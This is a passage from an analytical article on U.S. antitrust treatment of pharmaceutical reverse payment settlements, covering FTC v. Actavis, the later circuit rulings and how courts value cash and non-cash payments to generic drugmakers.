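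The patent's later failure did not matter to Anderson, because courts judge an agreement as of the day the parties sign it, and no court had yet ruled against the patent. He worried that companies would be less willing to seek patents and disclose their inventions if they faced treble damages whenever a patent later failed. But the companies could still be liable for promises that went further than the patent, such as a promise not to sell products that did not infringe.

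Other judges developed this reasoning into the scope-of-the-patent test. Under this test, as the Eleventh Circuit later stated it, a reverse payment settlement is immune from antitrust law if it excludes no more competition than the patent could, unless the patent suit was a sham or the company obtained the patent by fraud. The Eleventh Circuit ruled for Schering-Plough against the FTC on similar grounds in 2005. The Second Circuit followed in a 2006 case about the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, and the Federal Circuit in a 2008 case about the antibiotic Cipro. These courts also wanted to protect settlements because patent suits are complex and expensive.

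The FTC contended that all three courts had misapplied the antitrust laws. Patent Docs' *Reverse Payments in Generic Drug Settlements* (2010), a blog post critical of the agency, replied that the FTC itself might be misapplying them, since Cardizem was the only recent appeals ruling that supported its position.

But the scope-of-the-patent test assumes that the patent would hold up in court, which is what the lawsuit was meant to decide. A patent that would probably fail can have the same claims and expiry date as one that would probably survive, so under the test the owner of either could pay a challenger to stay out of the market until the patent expired. The American Antitrust Institute, which favors strong enforcement, called the result "virtual per se legality".

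### Presuming harm and letting the companies answer

In July 2012 the Third Circuit rejected the scope-of-patent test in a case about K-Dur, a potassium supplement made by Schering-Plough. The plaintiffs were wholesalers and retailers who had bought the drug, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Third Circuit Rejects Scope-of-Patent Test in Antitrust Challenge to K-Dur Patent Settlement*. Upsher, one of the generic companies, had agreed to delay its version for four years.

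The Third Circuit ordered trial judges to apply a "quick look" test. Under this test, any payment to a generic challenger that agreed to delay entry would count as initial evidence of an unreasonable restraint, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Assessing Reverse Payment Settlements Under the Antitrust Laws* (2012). JD Supra's *U.S. Third Circuit Rejects “Scope of the Patent” Test in K-Dur* explains that the companies could respond by showing that the agreement had a purpose other than delay or that it offered some benefit to competition. Judges were to look at the "economic realities" of the settlement, regardless of how the companies had labeled the payment.

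The judges reasoned that the public benefit of having courts test weak patents and strike them down outweighs the general preference for settling lawsuits. Hittinger and Esposito, in *In re K-Dur Antitrust Litigation* (2013), called the ruling a controversial departure from the prevailing standard. Schering-Plough had beaten the FTC in one circuit but now faced a presumption in another that it had violated antitrust law.

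The quick look avoids the main faults of the other two tests, since the companies can defend themselves and the patent does not excuse everything. However, it applied to any payment in return for delay. If a brand pays no more than it saves in legal costs, there is no sign that it bought extra delay, yet it would still have had to defend the settlement. A quick look is also meant for agreements that are obviously harmful. It was hard to claim that these settlements were in 2012, after three appeals courts had examined them and let them stand.

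### The AndroGel case reaches the Supreme Court

The FTC filed its complaint about AndroGel in January 2009 against Solvay and the three generic companies it had agreed to pay. A trial judge dismissed the complaint the next year, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 2012. Under the scope-of-the-patent test, the case failed before anyone had heard evidence because the generic companies' promise to stay out of the market ended before the patent did.

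The payments therefore did not matter, though Solvay had promised between $243 million and $342 million in total. No court had yet examined whether the generic companies' help with marketing and manufacturing was worth that much.

In June 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to three to send the case back, with Justice Samuel Alito taking no part. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the majority that a reverse payment can sometimes violate antitrust law, and that the FTC should have a chance to prove that this one did.

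Breyer was willing to assume that the settlement excluded no more competition than Solvay's patent could, but he denied that this made it lawful. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude a product only if the patent is valid and the product infringes it. Solvay and the generic companies disputed both points in their lawsuit, and they settled before a court could decide them.

He also argued that the Court had long applied antitrust law to agreements between patent owners, including settlements. In 1963, for instance, it condemned an agreement among three sewing machine companies that had settled their patent disputes and given the broadest claims to the company best able to enforce them against others. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in his dissent that the patent owners in each of these cases had done something no patent allows. The sewing machine companies had acted together against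 Japanese competitors, and in other cases patent owners had pooled their patents to fix prices.

Roberts seems to have the better reading of these precedents, because none of them involved a single patent owner that paid a challenger to drop its case. They do show that an agreement settling a lawsuit is still subject to antitrust law, so the majority could adopt its rule, but the precedents did not require it.

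The two sides also disagreed about what Congress wanted. Breyer noted that the Hatch-Waxman Act makes patents easier to challenge and that its sponsors had publicly condemned deals to delay generics. Roberts answered that no statute is meant to achieve its purpose at all costs, and that Congress had passed none of 11 bills on the subject since 2006.

### The majority's five considerations

The Eleventh Circuit had feared that an antitrust case would force the companies to try the patent after all, at great expense. Breyer accepted that settlements are valuable and patent trials costly, but gave five reasons for letting the FTC proceed:

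1. Reverse payments can do real harm to competition. Suppose a patent with ten years left earns its owner $50 million a year above what it would make with competition. Losing the patent case could cost the owner $500 million, most of which buyers would save. If the owner pays the challenger to stay out, the two companies divide the $500 million and buyers save nothing. Sometimes the challenger even receives more than it could have earned by winning. A group of 118 professors estimated that this had happened with AndroGel.
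2. The harm will sometimes have no justification. A payment may only match the legal costs that the brand saves, or may be a fair price for services such as distributing the drug. The companies can prove this in the antitrust case, but the possibility is no reason to dismiss the case at the start.
3. A brand that can cause this harm probably has market power. The patent helps to provide it, and a company that could not charge more than a competitive price would have no reason to pay large sums to keep others out.
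4. A court can usually judge the settlement without trying the patent, because a large payment that nobody can explain suggests that the brand had serious doubts about its patent.
5. The companies can still settle. The brand can let the generic enter before the patent expires and pay it nothing. If they prefer a settlement with a payment, the court should find out why, and a wish to share monopoly profits is not an acceptable reason.

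The FTC wanted the Court to presume that reverse payments are unlawful, much as the Third Circuit had done. Breyer refused, because the likely harm depends on the size of the payment, how it compares with the legal costs the brand expected, whether it was for other services, and whether it has any other convincing justification. The harm may also differ from one industry to another.

So the FTC has to prove its case under the rule of reason, but Breyer wrote that the amount of proof should vary with the circumstances. The FTC need not litigate the patent's validity or refute every possible theory in the companies' favor, he wrote, and he left the details to trial judges. In practice, the main difference from K-Dur is that the plaintiff must start by showing a large and unexplained payment, whereas the Third Circuit required only a payment and a delay.

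### Can a payment stand in for a patent trial?

Breyer called the size of an unexplained payment a "workable surrogate" for the weakness of the patent. Roberts objected that a company could be 95% sure its patent was valid and still pay a lot to eliminate the remaining risk.

Breyer's own example shows that Roberts has a point. A brand with $500 million at stake and a 5% chance of losing faces an average loss of $25 million. If settling also saves it $10 million in legal costs, it could sensibly pay up to $35 million to keep the generic out for all ten years. That payment would be more than three times its legal costs, even though the patent is strong.

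The size of a payment is better evidence of the patent's strength when a court compares it with the profit at stake. If the brand paid $250 million for the same ten years, it would be spending $240 million beyond its legal costs to protect $500 million. That makes sense only if the brand thought it had at least a 48% chance of losing, or if it was unusually afraid of risk. Breyer did not require this comparison, and without it a court cannot tell whether a large payment protects a weak patent or a strong patent on a very profitable drug.

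He had another answer that does not depend on how weak the patent is. Even if the brand paid to remove a small risk, he wrote, the payment still prevented "the risk of competition", which is the harm that concerns antitrust law. In the example, the settlement took away buyers' 5% chance of ten years of competition, which is worth half a year on average. A court can see that the companies traded away this chance for money without knowing whether the patent was valid.

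### The case for the dissent

Roberts argued that a patent gives its owner a limited monopoly as a reward for invention, so conduct that would otherwise violate antitrust law is lawful within the patent's limits. In his view, Solvay had paid competitors to respect its patent and had ended a three-year lawsuit. Nobody claimed that the suit was a sham or that Solvay had obtained the patent by fraud. Roberts considered the patent's validity a question for patent law, and he said Congress had not told courts to decide it in an antitrust case.

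He also argued that judges cannot avoid the question of whether the patent is valid. If it is, the brand was entitled to exclude the generic, and it will raise this defense when sued. The antitrust court must then either try the patent's validity or refuse to hear the brand's best defense. A trial would remove much of the reason to settle, and the generic would have to defend a patent it had just attacked. Refusing to hear the defense would take away the monopoly the patent is supposed to confer.

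The majority did not say what a trial judge should do when a brand offers to prove that its patent was valid. Breyer wrote only that it is "normally" unnecessary to try the patent.

Roberts illustrated the point with a hypothetical. A brand tires of a lawsuit and pays its first challenger a large sum to settle. A second challenger then sues, hoping for a similar payment. This time the brand keeps litigating, and the Supreme Court unanimously upholds the patent. Under the majority's rule, the first settlement could still be illegal, even though the brand had only done what its valid patent allowed.

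This result seems reasonable because the companies did not know how the second case would end when they settled the first. The judges who created the scope-of-the-patent test also looked at settlements from the day of signing. The Eleventh Circuit did not hold it against Abbott that a court struck down its patent five months after the settlement. By the same reasoning, a later ruling upholding a patent probably should not make a settlement legal. The dissent's approach would also protect settlements over invalid patents, because the payment keeps the challenger from proving its case.

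Roberts made a stronger argument when he warned that the majority's reasoning would extend beyond settlements with payments. If it is wrong to take away a chance that a court will strike down the patent, then a settlement that lets the generic in early without a payment is also suspect, because it ends the challenge too. Breyer simply treated early entry as good for buyers. Economics offers a better reason to distinguish the two kinds of settlement, because a payment lets the companies agree on a later entry date than their chances in court would support.

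Roberts noted that the same argument applies to other things a brand might offer instead of cash, and the majority did not say how far its rule extended.

Roberts also doubted that companies would settle as often if they could not use money. Negotiators reach agreement more easily when they have more to trade, and a generic suit can cost about $10 million. But the FTC's count of earlier settlements suggests that many cases can still settle under the majority's rule. Roberts added that generics might bring fewer challenges if they could not hope for a payment. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FTC v. Actavis* pointed out that Judge Richard Posner had made the same argument a decade earlier. However, buyers gain little from a challenge if the brand pays the generic to drop it.

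The dissent's most practical complaint was that the majority's test created uncertainty. "Good luck to the district courts", Roberts wrote. Companies could apply the scope-of-the-patent test by comparing two dates, and Cardizem set an equally simple prohibition. Under the majority's test, they had to weigh a list of factors and faced treble damages if they misjudged it.

### What the patent contributed

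These settlements would have been much easier to condemn if no patent had been involved. The question the justices agreed to decide, printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis* (2012), starts from the general rule that an established company may not pay a potential competitor to stay out of its market. It cites *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia*, a 1990 ruling on an agreement not to compete. Anderson would have found Abbott's agreements per se illegal if Abbott had not owned a patent. Roberts also described the patent as a defense for otherwise illegal conduct.

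The patent mattered because, if it was valid, the AndroGel settlement sped up competition instead of delaying it. A judge could not tell from the agreement alone which effect the settlement had, and per se rules are for agreements whose harm a judge can predict from their type. By contrast, if a rival is already free and able to sell, a payment to stay out can only delay competition.

Breyer's reasons for refusing to presume harm were the size of the payment, the legal costs it saved, the services it might have bought and any other justification. He did not give the patent as a reason. Saved legal costs can explain a payment only when there is a real dispute to settle, because two companies with no lawsuit between them have no such costs to save. Companies in any industry could say that a payment was for services, whether or not a patent was involved.

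His refusal also applied only to reverse payment settlements "in the context we here discuss", meaning the settlement of drug patent suits. Companies that have no patent therefore cannot rely on Actavis to get a full inquiry under the rule of reason. They would need another reason to think the rival could not lawfully have competed, or a legitimate joint project that required the rival's promise to stay out.

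## Deciding whether a settlement contains a large, unexplained payment

After Actavis, an antitrust case over a drug patent settlement starts with a search for a large payment that the companies cannot explain. Finding one can take work, because a settlement may consist of several contracts about several drugs, with money, goods and licenses moving in both directions. The search has four steps:

1. List everything of value that the generic gets besides the right to sell the disputed drug from an agreed date. Include any other contracts the two companies sign at about the same time.
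2. Put a price on each item as of the day of signing.
3. Subtract the legal costs that the brand saves by settling, and the fair value of any goods, services or rights that the generic provides.
4. Ask what explains the rest.

The cost to the brand matters most in step 2 because the formula for the minimum delay uses it. The generic's gain may be a different amount, but it helps explain why the generic agreed to wait.

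### Cash

A cash payment is easy to value. In the AndroGel settlement, Solvay's yearly payments to Actavis totaled $171 million to $270 million over nine years. Because they were spread out, the payments were worth less on the day of signing, about $109 million to $173 million at an interest rate of 10%. If Solvay saved $10 million in legal costs, at least $99 million remains to be explained.

The companies claim that the money paid for promoting AndroGel. A court can test this by asking what an independent sales company would have charged, whether Solvay wanted more promotion before the settlement talks, and whether Solvay checked that Actavis did the work. The court subtracts only the fair value of the promotion from the total payment. If the promotion was worth $20 million, Solvay still has to explain the other $79 million.

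Legal costs alone explain some cash payments. In *Federal Trade Commission v. AbbVie Inc*, Judge Hardiman (2020) described one from a later round of AndroGel patent suits. In 2011 the drug's new owner, Abbott, settled with the generic maker Perrigo and paid $2 million for Perrigo's legal expenses.

### The promise not to sell an authorized generic

In *King Drug Company of Florence, Inc. v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit had to decide whether a brand-name drugmaker's promise not to sell its own generic during the 180-day exclusivity period counts as a payment.

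The drug was Lamictal, which treats epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Teva filed the first generic application in 2002, and the brand-name maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sued. In early 2005 the trial judge ruled that the main claim of GSK's patent was invalid. The companies settled the next month, before he ruled on the remaining claims. GSK let Teva sell chewable tablets about three years before the patent expired, but that market was worth only about $50 million a year. In the $2 billion market for ordinary tablets, Teva might have to wait until July 2008, the month the patent expired. GSK also promised not to sell its own generic tablets until January 2009, after Teva's 180 days had ended.

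Drug wholesalers sued, and a trial judge dismissed their case because no money had gone from GSK to Teva. The Third Circuit reinstated it, reasoning that the promise, like cash, could persuade Teva to drop its challenge and accept a later entry date, harming buyers in the same way.

GSK and Teva replied that the promise was in effect an exclusive license, which patent law expressly allows. The judges answered that the right to grant licenses does not include using them to buy off a challenger. Solvay, after all, had also given Actavis a license to enter early, and that had not protected Solvay's cash payments from antitrust scrutiny. The companies also argued that Teva had gained only from early entry. But early entry alone could not have given Teva the whole generic market for 180 days, because without the promise GSK could have sold a generic too.

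The First Circuit reached the same conclusion in *In re Loestrin 24 Fe Antitrust Litigation* (2016), a case about an oral contraceptive. The trial judge had found a complex settlement without cash "almost impossible to measure" by the standards in Actavis, according to the National Law Review's *First Circuit Agrees Non-Cash Reverse Payments Are Subject to Antitrust Scrutiny*. The appeals judges noted that "payment" is broader than "cash". They agreed that the size of the payment is central and may be hard to calculate but, as JD Supra reported, they considered difficult calculations normal in antitrust cases.

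The Lamictal promise is an example. A 2011 FTC study quoted by the Third Circuit found that competition from an authorized generic cuts the first generic's revenue by 40% to 52% on average. The agency also reported that generic wholesale prices average 80% of the brand's earlier price without an authorized generic and 70% with one. A group of states supporting the wholesalers put generic Lamictal sales in 2008 at $671 million. Teva launched that July, so this figure is roughly its revenue for the 180 days, although the last few weeks of that period fell in 2009.

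| During the 180 days | Generic price, as a share of the brand's | Teva's revenue | Revenue of GSK's generic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK stays out | 80% | $671M | $0 | $671M |
| GSK sells a generic, Teva loses 40% | 70% | $403M | $184M | $587M |
| GSK sells a generic, Teva loses 52% | 70% | $322M | $265M | $587M |

The table assumes that buyers would have bought the same number of generic tablets in each case. On that assumption, GSK's promise raised Teva's revenue by between $268 million and $349 million, while GSK gave up between $184 million and $265 million. Teva gained $84 million more than GSK lost, and the difference came from buyers, who paid the higher generic price.

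These figures are revenues, and the effect on profits would be smaller. With a competitor, Teva would have saved the cost of the tablets it no longer made, and GSK would have had to make and distribute its own. The estimate should also allow for the chance that GSK would not have launched a generic anyway. If a launch had been only 50% likely, GSK's promise not to launch would have been worth half as much as if a launch were certain. In a later case about the antidepressant Effexor, the companies argued that the brand, Wyeth, rarely sold its own generics. The Third Circuit still let the case go ahead because the promise could plausibly have been valuable despite this history.

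Even a quarter of the lowest figure would be several times GSK's likely legal costs, but the implied delay may still be short. If GSK gave up $184 million, saved $10 million in legal costs and stood to lose as much as $2 billion a year from generic entry, the formula gives a minimum delay of about a month.

Teva's conduct is further evidence that the promise mattered. When GSK offered Lamictal to pharmacies at a generic price just before Teva's launch, Teva sued to protect its exclusive position. It told the court that GSK's promise had helped persuade it to drop its defenses in the patent case.

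### Payments that involve another drug

A brand can also pay by forgiving a debt. Pfizer and the generic maker Ranbaxy settled patent disputes around the world in one agreement, which delayed Ranbaxy's version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor. As Hardiman recounted, the agreement also ended Pfizer's claim for damages over another drug, Accupril, whose generic version Ranbaxy had launched at risk. Pfizer settled that claim for $1 million, although Accupril had earned more than $500 million a year and Pfizer had told a court that Ranbaxy's sales "decimated" that business.

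On paper, this looked like an ordinary settlement, with the accused company paying the patent holder, Pfizer, $1 million. But the buyers alleged that Pfizer had given up a strong claim over one drug to delay competition for another. A court would value what Pfizer gave up by multiplying the likely damages by Pfizer's chance of winning, then subtracting the $1 million. If the damages were $200 million and Pfizer had an 80% chance of winning, it gave up $159 million. The Third Circuit let the case proceed in 2017, because otherwise any brand-name company could hide a payment by having the generic company pay a token sum. Accepting a discount on a doubtful claim is still an ordinary way to settle.

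A deal over the cholesterol drug TriCor was harder to classify. Abbott sued Teva in 2011 over a generic version of another drug, AndroGel, and they settled that December, with Teva allowed to start selling its generic in December 2014. The same day, Abbott agreed to supply Teva with generic TriCor for four years. Teva already had permission to sell generic TriCor from July 2012, but it could not get FDA approval for its own version. Teva would pay Abbott the cost of making the drug plus a percentage, as well as a royalty.

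The trial judge examined the two contracts separately and found no payment from Abbott in either. In its appeal brief, the FTC (2019) argued that he should have examined them together. The Third Circuit agreed in 2020. Judge Hardiman wrote that the legality of a reverse payment depends mainly on its economic substance, not its form.

The FTC alleged that Teva expected nearly $175 million in sales from the TriCor deal, more than it projected it would earn by winning the AndroGel suit and selling its own version. It also alleged that Abbott expected to lose about $100 million in TriCor revenue, that Abbott's income from the deal would fall far short of that loss, and that the royalty terms were worse for Abbott than those in its other authorized-generic agreements of the time. The $175 million overstates Teva's gain because Teva had to pay Abbott out of those sales. Abbott's expected loss is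 the better measure, and it is hard to see why Abbott would accept it without getting something in return.

According to *First Circuit Boosts Antitrust Challenges to Pay-for-Delay Settlements*, a note by the law firm Constantine Cannon, one of the generic companies in Loestrin, Lupin, agreed to wait until July 2014 to sell its version of the drug. In return, it also got a license for another drug, Femcon Fe, and the right to sell a generic version of a third, Asacol.

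### Are the side deals worth their price?

Side deals are hardest to judge when the brand receives something it might really want. Forest Laboratories sold Bystolic, a blood pressure drug, under a patent that ran until December 2021. In 2012 and 2013 it settled with seven generic makers, which all agreed to wait until three months before the patent expired. Forest paid between $200,000 and $2 million toward legal costs in each settlement. At about the same time, it made six other arrangements, which the Second Circuit examined in FindLaw's *CVS Pharmacy, Inc. v. Forest Laboratories Inc*:

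| Generic maker | What Forest would receive | Alleged payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hetero | At least half of its supply of Bystolic's active ingredient for five years | At least $37.5M |
| Torrent | Ten patents, most still to be granted, for a new drug related to Bystolic | $5M, plus up to $12M |
| Alkem and Indchemie | At least 45% of its supply of two finished drugs | At least $20M |
| Glenmark | Joint research on new compounds and the first right to negotiate a license | $15M |
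| Amerigen | Royalties on eight products in development | $5M, plus up to $20M |
| Watson | Unclear | At least $15M, through a third company |

Drug buyers sued, claiming that Forest did not need what it had bought. For example, Forest had arranged only seven months earlier for another company, Janssen, to supply all the active ingredient it needed. Forest's lawyers had also called the disputed arrangements "side deals" in emails.

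Judge Dennis Jacobs, writing for the Second Circuit in 2024, found a plausible business reason for each deal. Forest had warned investors about relying on single suppliers, and Hetero was an obvious second source because it planned to make the same ingredient for its own generic. If another supplier offered a price 15% lower and Hetero did not match it, Forest could cut its minimum purchases from 50% of its needs to 20%. Forest could also recover its milestone payments from Amerigen if none of the eight products reached the market within five years. A company disguising a bribe would have little reason to include such terms. The buyers admitted that they could not tell how the money had reached Watson.

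Jacobs also observed that the $17 million for Torrent's patents was small for Forest, which another firm soon bought for $25 billion. Forest's size does not show whether the patents were worth $17 million. The prices that Forest or a similar company had paid for comparable patents would be a better test, and Jacobs faulted the buyers for offering too few useful comparisons.

The pattern across the deals is more suspicious than any one of them. A need for a second supplier may explain the Hetero contract, but it does not explain why Forest made deals with so many of the companies it was suing, all within about a year. Jacobs said he had considered the deals both individually and together, and found it natural for companies to agree on business terms while settling. The timing is consistent with his view, but also with Forest using the deals to buy delay. Forest's internal valuations might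 have shown which explanation was right, but the buyers lost before they could ask for them.

### Who has to prove that the price was fair

The Bystolic case ended at the motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they make a violation plausible. If they do, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Much of the evidence about a side deal's value is in the companies' files, such as internal forecasts and emails about price. A rule that requires buyers to show at the start that the side deal's price was unfair can therefore end a case before they see the best evidence.

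The Third Circuit requires less of buyers who sue. In the Lipitor case, it reasoned that the companies have to justify a reverse payment, so buyers need not refute every possible justification in advance. Buyers also don't have to put a reliable figure on the payment. In the Effexor case, Teva had agreed to pay Wyeth royalties, which might have offset the value of Wyeth's promise not to sell its own generic. The judges said the royalties could prove a valid defense, but that deciding this would require expert analysis later in the case.

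In the Second Circuit, buyers must allege facts suggesting that a payment was both large and unjustified. Judge Jacobs agreed that buyers need not refute every explanation for a payment, but he required them to allege facts suggesting that the side deals were a pretext. He cited the high cost of antitrust discovery and the public interest in settling patent suits.

The FTC supported the buyers in Bystolic. According to FindLaw, it argued that the buyers had described enough "peculiar circumstances" to show that the settlements were not ordinary business deals. Jacobs disagreed, and noted that the agency had investigated Forest's settlements and decided not to sue. The FTC may have made that decision because it found little wrong, or just because it had stronger cases to bring.

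The law firm O'Melveny concluded that the buyers lost because they had not shown the deals to be shams. In its reading, the result did not depend on the size of the payments, or even on whether they exceeded the value of the services. The firm is right about size, since the court did not decide whether the payments were large. But its claim about the value of the services goes too far, because the judges relied on the lack of facts showing that Forest had paid more than fair value. Evidence of a clear overpayment would have helped the buyers.

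Both circuits rely on the First Circuit's statement in Loestrin that a plaintiff must allege facts showing a "large and unjustified reverse payment". They reached different results partly because the plaintiffs had different evidence. The FTC can demand documents before it sues, and in the TriCor case it could describe Abbott's expected loss and compare the royalty with those in other deals. The Bystolic buyers had the contracts but little to compare them with. The choice of court also matters, because the Second Circuit is more willing to accept a business explanation before discovery.

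This disadvantages private plaintiffs, who cannot demand internal documents before filing. Under the Third Circuit's approach, by contrast, a brand and a generic that really want to do business together may delay or drop the deal to avoid years of litigation.

### What does not count as a payment

Permission to enter before the patent expires is worth money to a generic, but the Supreme Court treated it as an ordinary way to settle. Many settlements, including Actavis's AndroGel agreement, also contain an acceleration clause, which lets the generic enter before its agreed date if another generic reaches the market first. All seven Bystolic settlements contained one. Perrigo's AndroGel settlement did too, and Perrigo's lawyer expected the clause to bring an earlier date because he thought Teva would probably win its own case. Teva settled instead, and Perrigo's date became only five days earlier.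 Jacobs cited an earlier ruling that such clauses increase competition once another generic has entered, but they also reduce the reward to another company for continuing to fight the patent.

A harder case concerned AbbVie's arthritis drug Humira. AbbVie let rivals sell their versions in Europe from 2018 but in the United States only from 2023. American buyers argued that early entry in Europe was payment for the later American date. The FTC's *UFCW Local 1500 Welfare Fund Amicus Brief* (2020), filed in the appeal, argues that a settlement's legality depends on whether it contains a large payment and why, not on "early" entry.

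The Seventh Circuit held in 2022 that the different dates were not a payment. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a payment could be unlawful if it exceeds any reasonable estimate of legal costs and is best understood as "a portion of the spoils from a market-division agreement". European and American patents are separate rights that can differ in strength and expiry date, so the companies might well have agreed on different dates even if they had negotiated over each market separately.

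The TriCor case shows why this cannot protect every agreement about another market. Abbott also gave Teva a chance to earn money elsewhere, and TriCor buyers may have benefited, but according to the FTC, Abbott would not have accepted those terms on their own. If a brand opens a foreign market much earlier than its patents there would justify, one could likewise ask whether it would have accepted those terms on their own.

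### How settlements changed after 2013

Brand-name drug companies were already promising not to launch authorized generics before Actavis, as GSK did in 2005. Once appeals courts ruled in 2015 and 2016 that such promises could count as payments, companies had less to gain from using them in place of cash. FTC staff who reviewed later settlements found few explicit promises of this kind, and most of the remaining cash payments covered modest legal fees.

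Some newer agreements use royalties to discourage the brand-name company from selling its own generic version, called an authorized generic. The generic company pays the brand-name company a share of its sales, but that share falls, sometimes to zero, if the brand-name company launches an authorized generic. The brand-name company is still free to launch one, so a court has to work out whether doing so would be profitable despite the lost royalties.

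Suppose that GSK had made no promise to Teva, and that Teva had agreed to pay a 30% royalty that would end if GSK launched its own generic. GSK would receive $201 million in royalties if it stayed out. If competition would reduce Teva's revenue by 40%, GSK would take in only $184 million from its own generic, before the cost of making the tablets. GSK would therefore stay out, and Teva would keep $470 million instead of $403 million. Buyers would pay the same extra $84 million as under an explicit promise. If competition would reduce Teva's revenue by 52%, GSK could take in $265 million from its own generic, and the royalty would have to be about 40% to match that.

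## Proving harm, weighing justifications and setting damages

A plaintiff who finds a large, unexplained payment still has to win under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must prove market power and harm to competition, then answer any justification the companies offer, usually by pointing to a less restrictive settlement.

The FTC's case over Opana ER, an extended-release opioid painkiller, went through nearly all of these steps. An administrative law judge at the agency heard 37 witnesses, and the FTC's commissioners reviewed his decision. The Fifth Circuit then reviewed the commissioners' decision in *Impax Laboratories v. Federal Trade Commission*, in an opinion by Judge Costa (2021).

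### The Opana ER settlement

Endo began selling Opana ER in 2006. Impax filed the first generic application in late 2007, and Endo sued in January 2008, which held up FDA approval until June 2010. Endo expected a generic to take 85% of Opana ER's sales within three months and to cost it $100 million in revenue within six months.

Endo also planned what lawyers call a "product hop", withdrawing Opana ER and replacing it with a crush-resistant version under new patents. Most generic sales come from automatic substitution, in which a pharmacist replaces the prescribed brand with an equivalent generic. Impax's copy would not be equivalent to the new version, so pharmacists could not substitute it. Endo needed six to nine months to move patients to the new drug before a generic arrived. It forecast that the new drug would sell about $200 million a year by 2016 if it succeeded, but only $10 million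 if Impax launched first.

In early talks, Endo turned down four entry dates between January 2011 and January 2012. The FDA tentatively approved Impax's generic in May 2010, and Endo reopened the talks three days later. The companies settled in June, a few days into the patent trial and less than a week before full approval. Impax agreed to wait until January 1, 2013, nine months before the patents expired. In return, Endo gave Impax:

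- a promise not to sell its own generic until July 2013, which added $24.5 million to Impax's projected profits;
- a credit if sales of the original Opana ER fell by more than half before Impax entered;
- a license to Endo's existing and future patents on the drug;
- $10 million immediately, and up to $30 million later, for joint work on a treatment for Parkinson's disease.

The credit protected Impax against losses if the product hop ruined the market it was waiting to enter. Endo withdrew the original drug in March 2012, sales collapsed, and Endo had to pay Impax $102 million.

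The administrative law judge found that the settlement restricted competition but that its benefits outweighed the harm. The commissioners unanimously reversed him.

### Harm without a patent trial

Impax did not contest market power. Defendants in other cases do, usually by arguing that different drugs for the same condition compete with the brand. That argument would have been difficult here because Endo forecast that its drug would lose 85% of its sales to an identical product within three months. A drug that would lose so many sales so quickly to an identical product was probably priced well above the competitive level.

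Impax conceded that a large payment had helped bring about the settlement and was linked to the 2013 entry date. The FTC estimated that Endo saved only $3 million in legal costs by settling. Even if the Parkinson's research was worth the $10 million that Endo paid at signing, more than $100 million of the payment remained unexplained.

Impax argued that this did not prove harm unless the FTC also examined the strength of the patents. If Endo would almost certainly have won, Impax said, buyers gained from entry in January 2013. Costa replied that Actavis had rejected this argument, and that the payment replaced "the possibility of competition with the certainty of none." The FTC had shown that the threat of competition was real, he found, because FDA approval was days away, Impax had taken steps to launch, and the coming product hop gave Impax a reason to hurry.

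Costa added that if both companies had thought Endo was very likely to win, Impax would have been happy with a few months of early entry and no money. That may be true, but a company with a weak case would also accept $100 million. Endo's payment is better evidence that it doubted its case, because a company certain of winning would not pay so much to avoid a trial.

Endo stood to lose $100 million in revenue every six months, or about $500 million by January 2013. On those figures alone, paying $100 million more than it saved made sense if Endo saw at least a one-in-five chance of losing the patent case. Endo could therefore have made the payment even if it expected its patents to survive. The FTC could still win because the harm it had to show was the loss of a real chance of competition, as Justice Breyer reasoned in Actavis.

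Impax also argued that the settlement had turned out well. Endo later obtained more patents, and in 2015 and 2016 it won injunctions against generic versions of the new drug. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw that drug over safety concerns, and Endo did. By the time of the appeal, Impax's generic was the only extended-release oxymorphone that patients could buy. Costa refused to consider these later events because courts judge an agreement as of the day it was signed, a rule that had helped Abbott in 2003.

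### Why early entry did not excuse the deal

Impax claimed that its settlement with Endo helped competition by letting it enter nine months before the patents expired and by protecting it from any patents Endo might obtain later. The commissioners answered that neither benefit came from the payment, because Endo could have granted the license and early entry without paying Impax to accept a later date than it otherwise wanted.

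Impax and its supporters objected that the FTC had defined the restraint too narrowly. If the restraint is only the payment, a company can rarely prove a benefit, because a payment between companies does nothing for buyers. If the restraint is the whole settlement, companies can show a benefit from almost any deal that allows entry before the patent expires, including one that delays entry by years compared with the likely result of the lawsuit.

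The Fifth Circuit left this question open. Costa assumed the benefits were real and asked whether the companies could have achieved them with less harm.

### The settlement they could have made

The FTC had to prove that a settlement without payment was practical. The commissioners concluded that Endo would have accepted entry before 2013 if it had not had to pay, and Costa found enough evidence to support that conclusion.

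The commissioners relied partly on industry practice. Most settlements in the FTC's earlier count included no payment for delay, and more than 80% of settlements in the year after Actavis included no reverse payment. The commissioners also reasoned that if Endo paid more than $100 million for the 2013 date, it should have been willing to accept an earlier date without paying.

The testimony of Impax's chief negotiator also helped the FTC. He said at trial that Endo had been "adamant" about preventing entry before 2013. Earlier, he had said he could not remember whether Impax had tried to get an earlier date or whether Endo had refused one. The commissioners disbelieved him and treated his new certainty as evidence that an earlier date had been possible. They also noted that Impax had asked for January 2012 and ended up with January 2013, with no sign that anyone had considered the months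 in between.

Endo had an unusual reason to refuse a generic entry date in 2012. It introduced the new drug that March and needed six to nine months to switch patients to it, so a generic launch in the summer could have disrupted the switch. But accepting this as a defense would reward Endo for wanting the delay so badly. Costa cited a law review note by Kevin Soter, which warned against letting defendants escape liability by insisting they would have accepted only an illegal deal. Impax could not rely on its own reluctance to give up a share of the monopoly profits either.

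The commissioners thought Endo and Impax could also have settled on the same 2013 entry date without the payment. Buyers would still have been better off, since Endo would have been free to sell its own generic against Impax's from the first day.

The Fifth Circuit asked only whether a reasonable factfinder could have agreed with the commissioners, so another tribunal could decide on similar evidence that the companies had no practical alternative. But the reasoning applies to most reverse payments, because a brand-name company willing to pay for later generic entry will usually accept an earlier date if it can keep the money.

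### What private buyers must prove as well

The FTC won without showing when Impax would have started selling if Endo had paid nothing. It asked only for an order against similar settlements in future, so it did not need to calculate anyone's loss.

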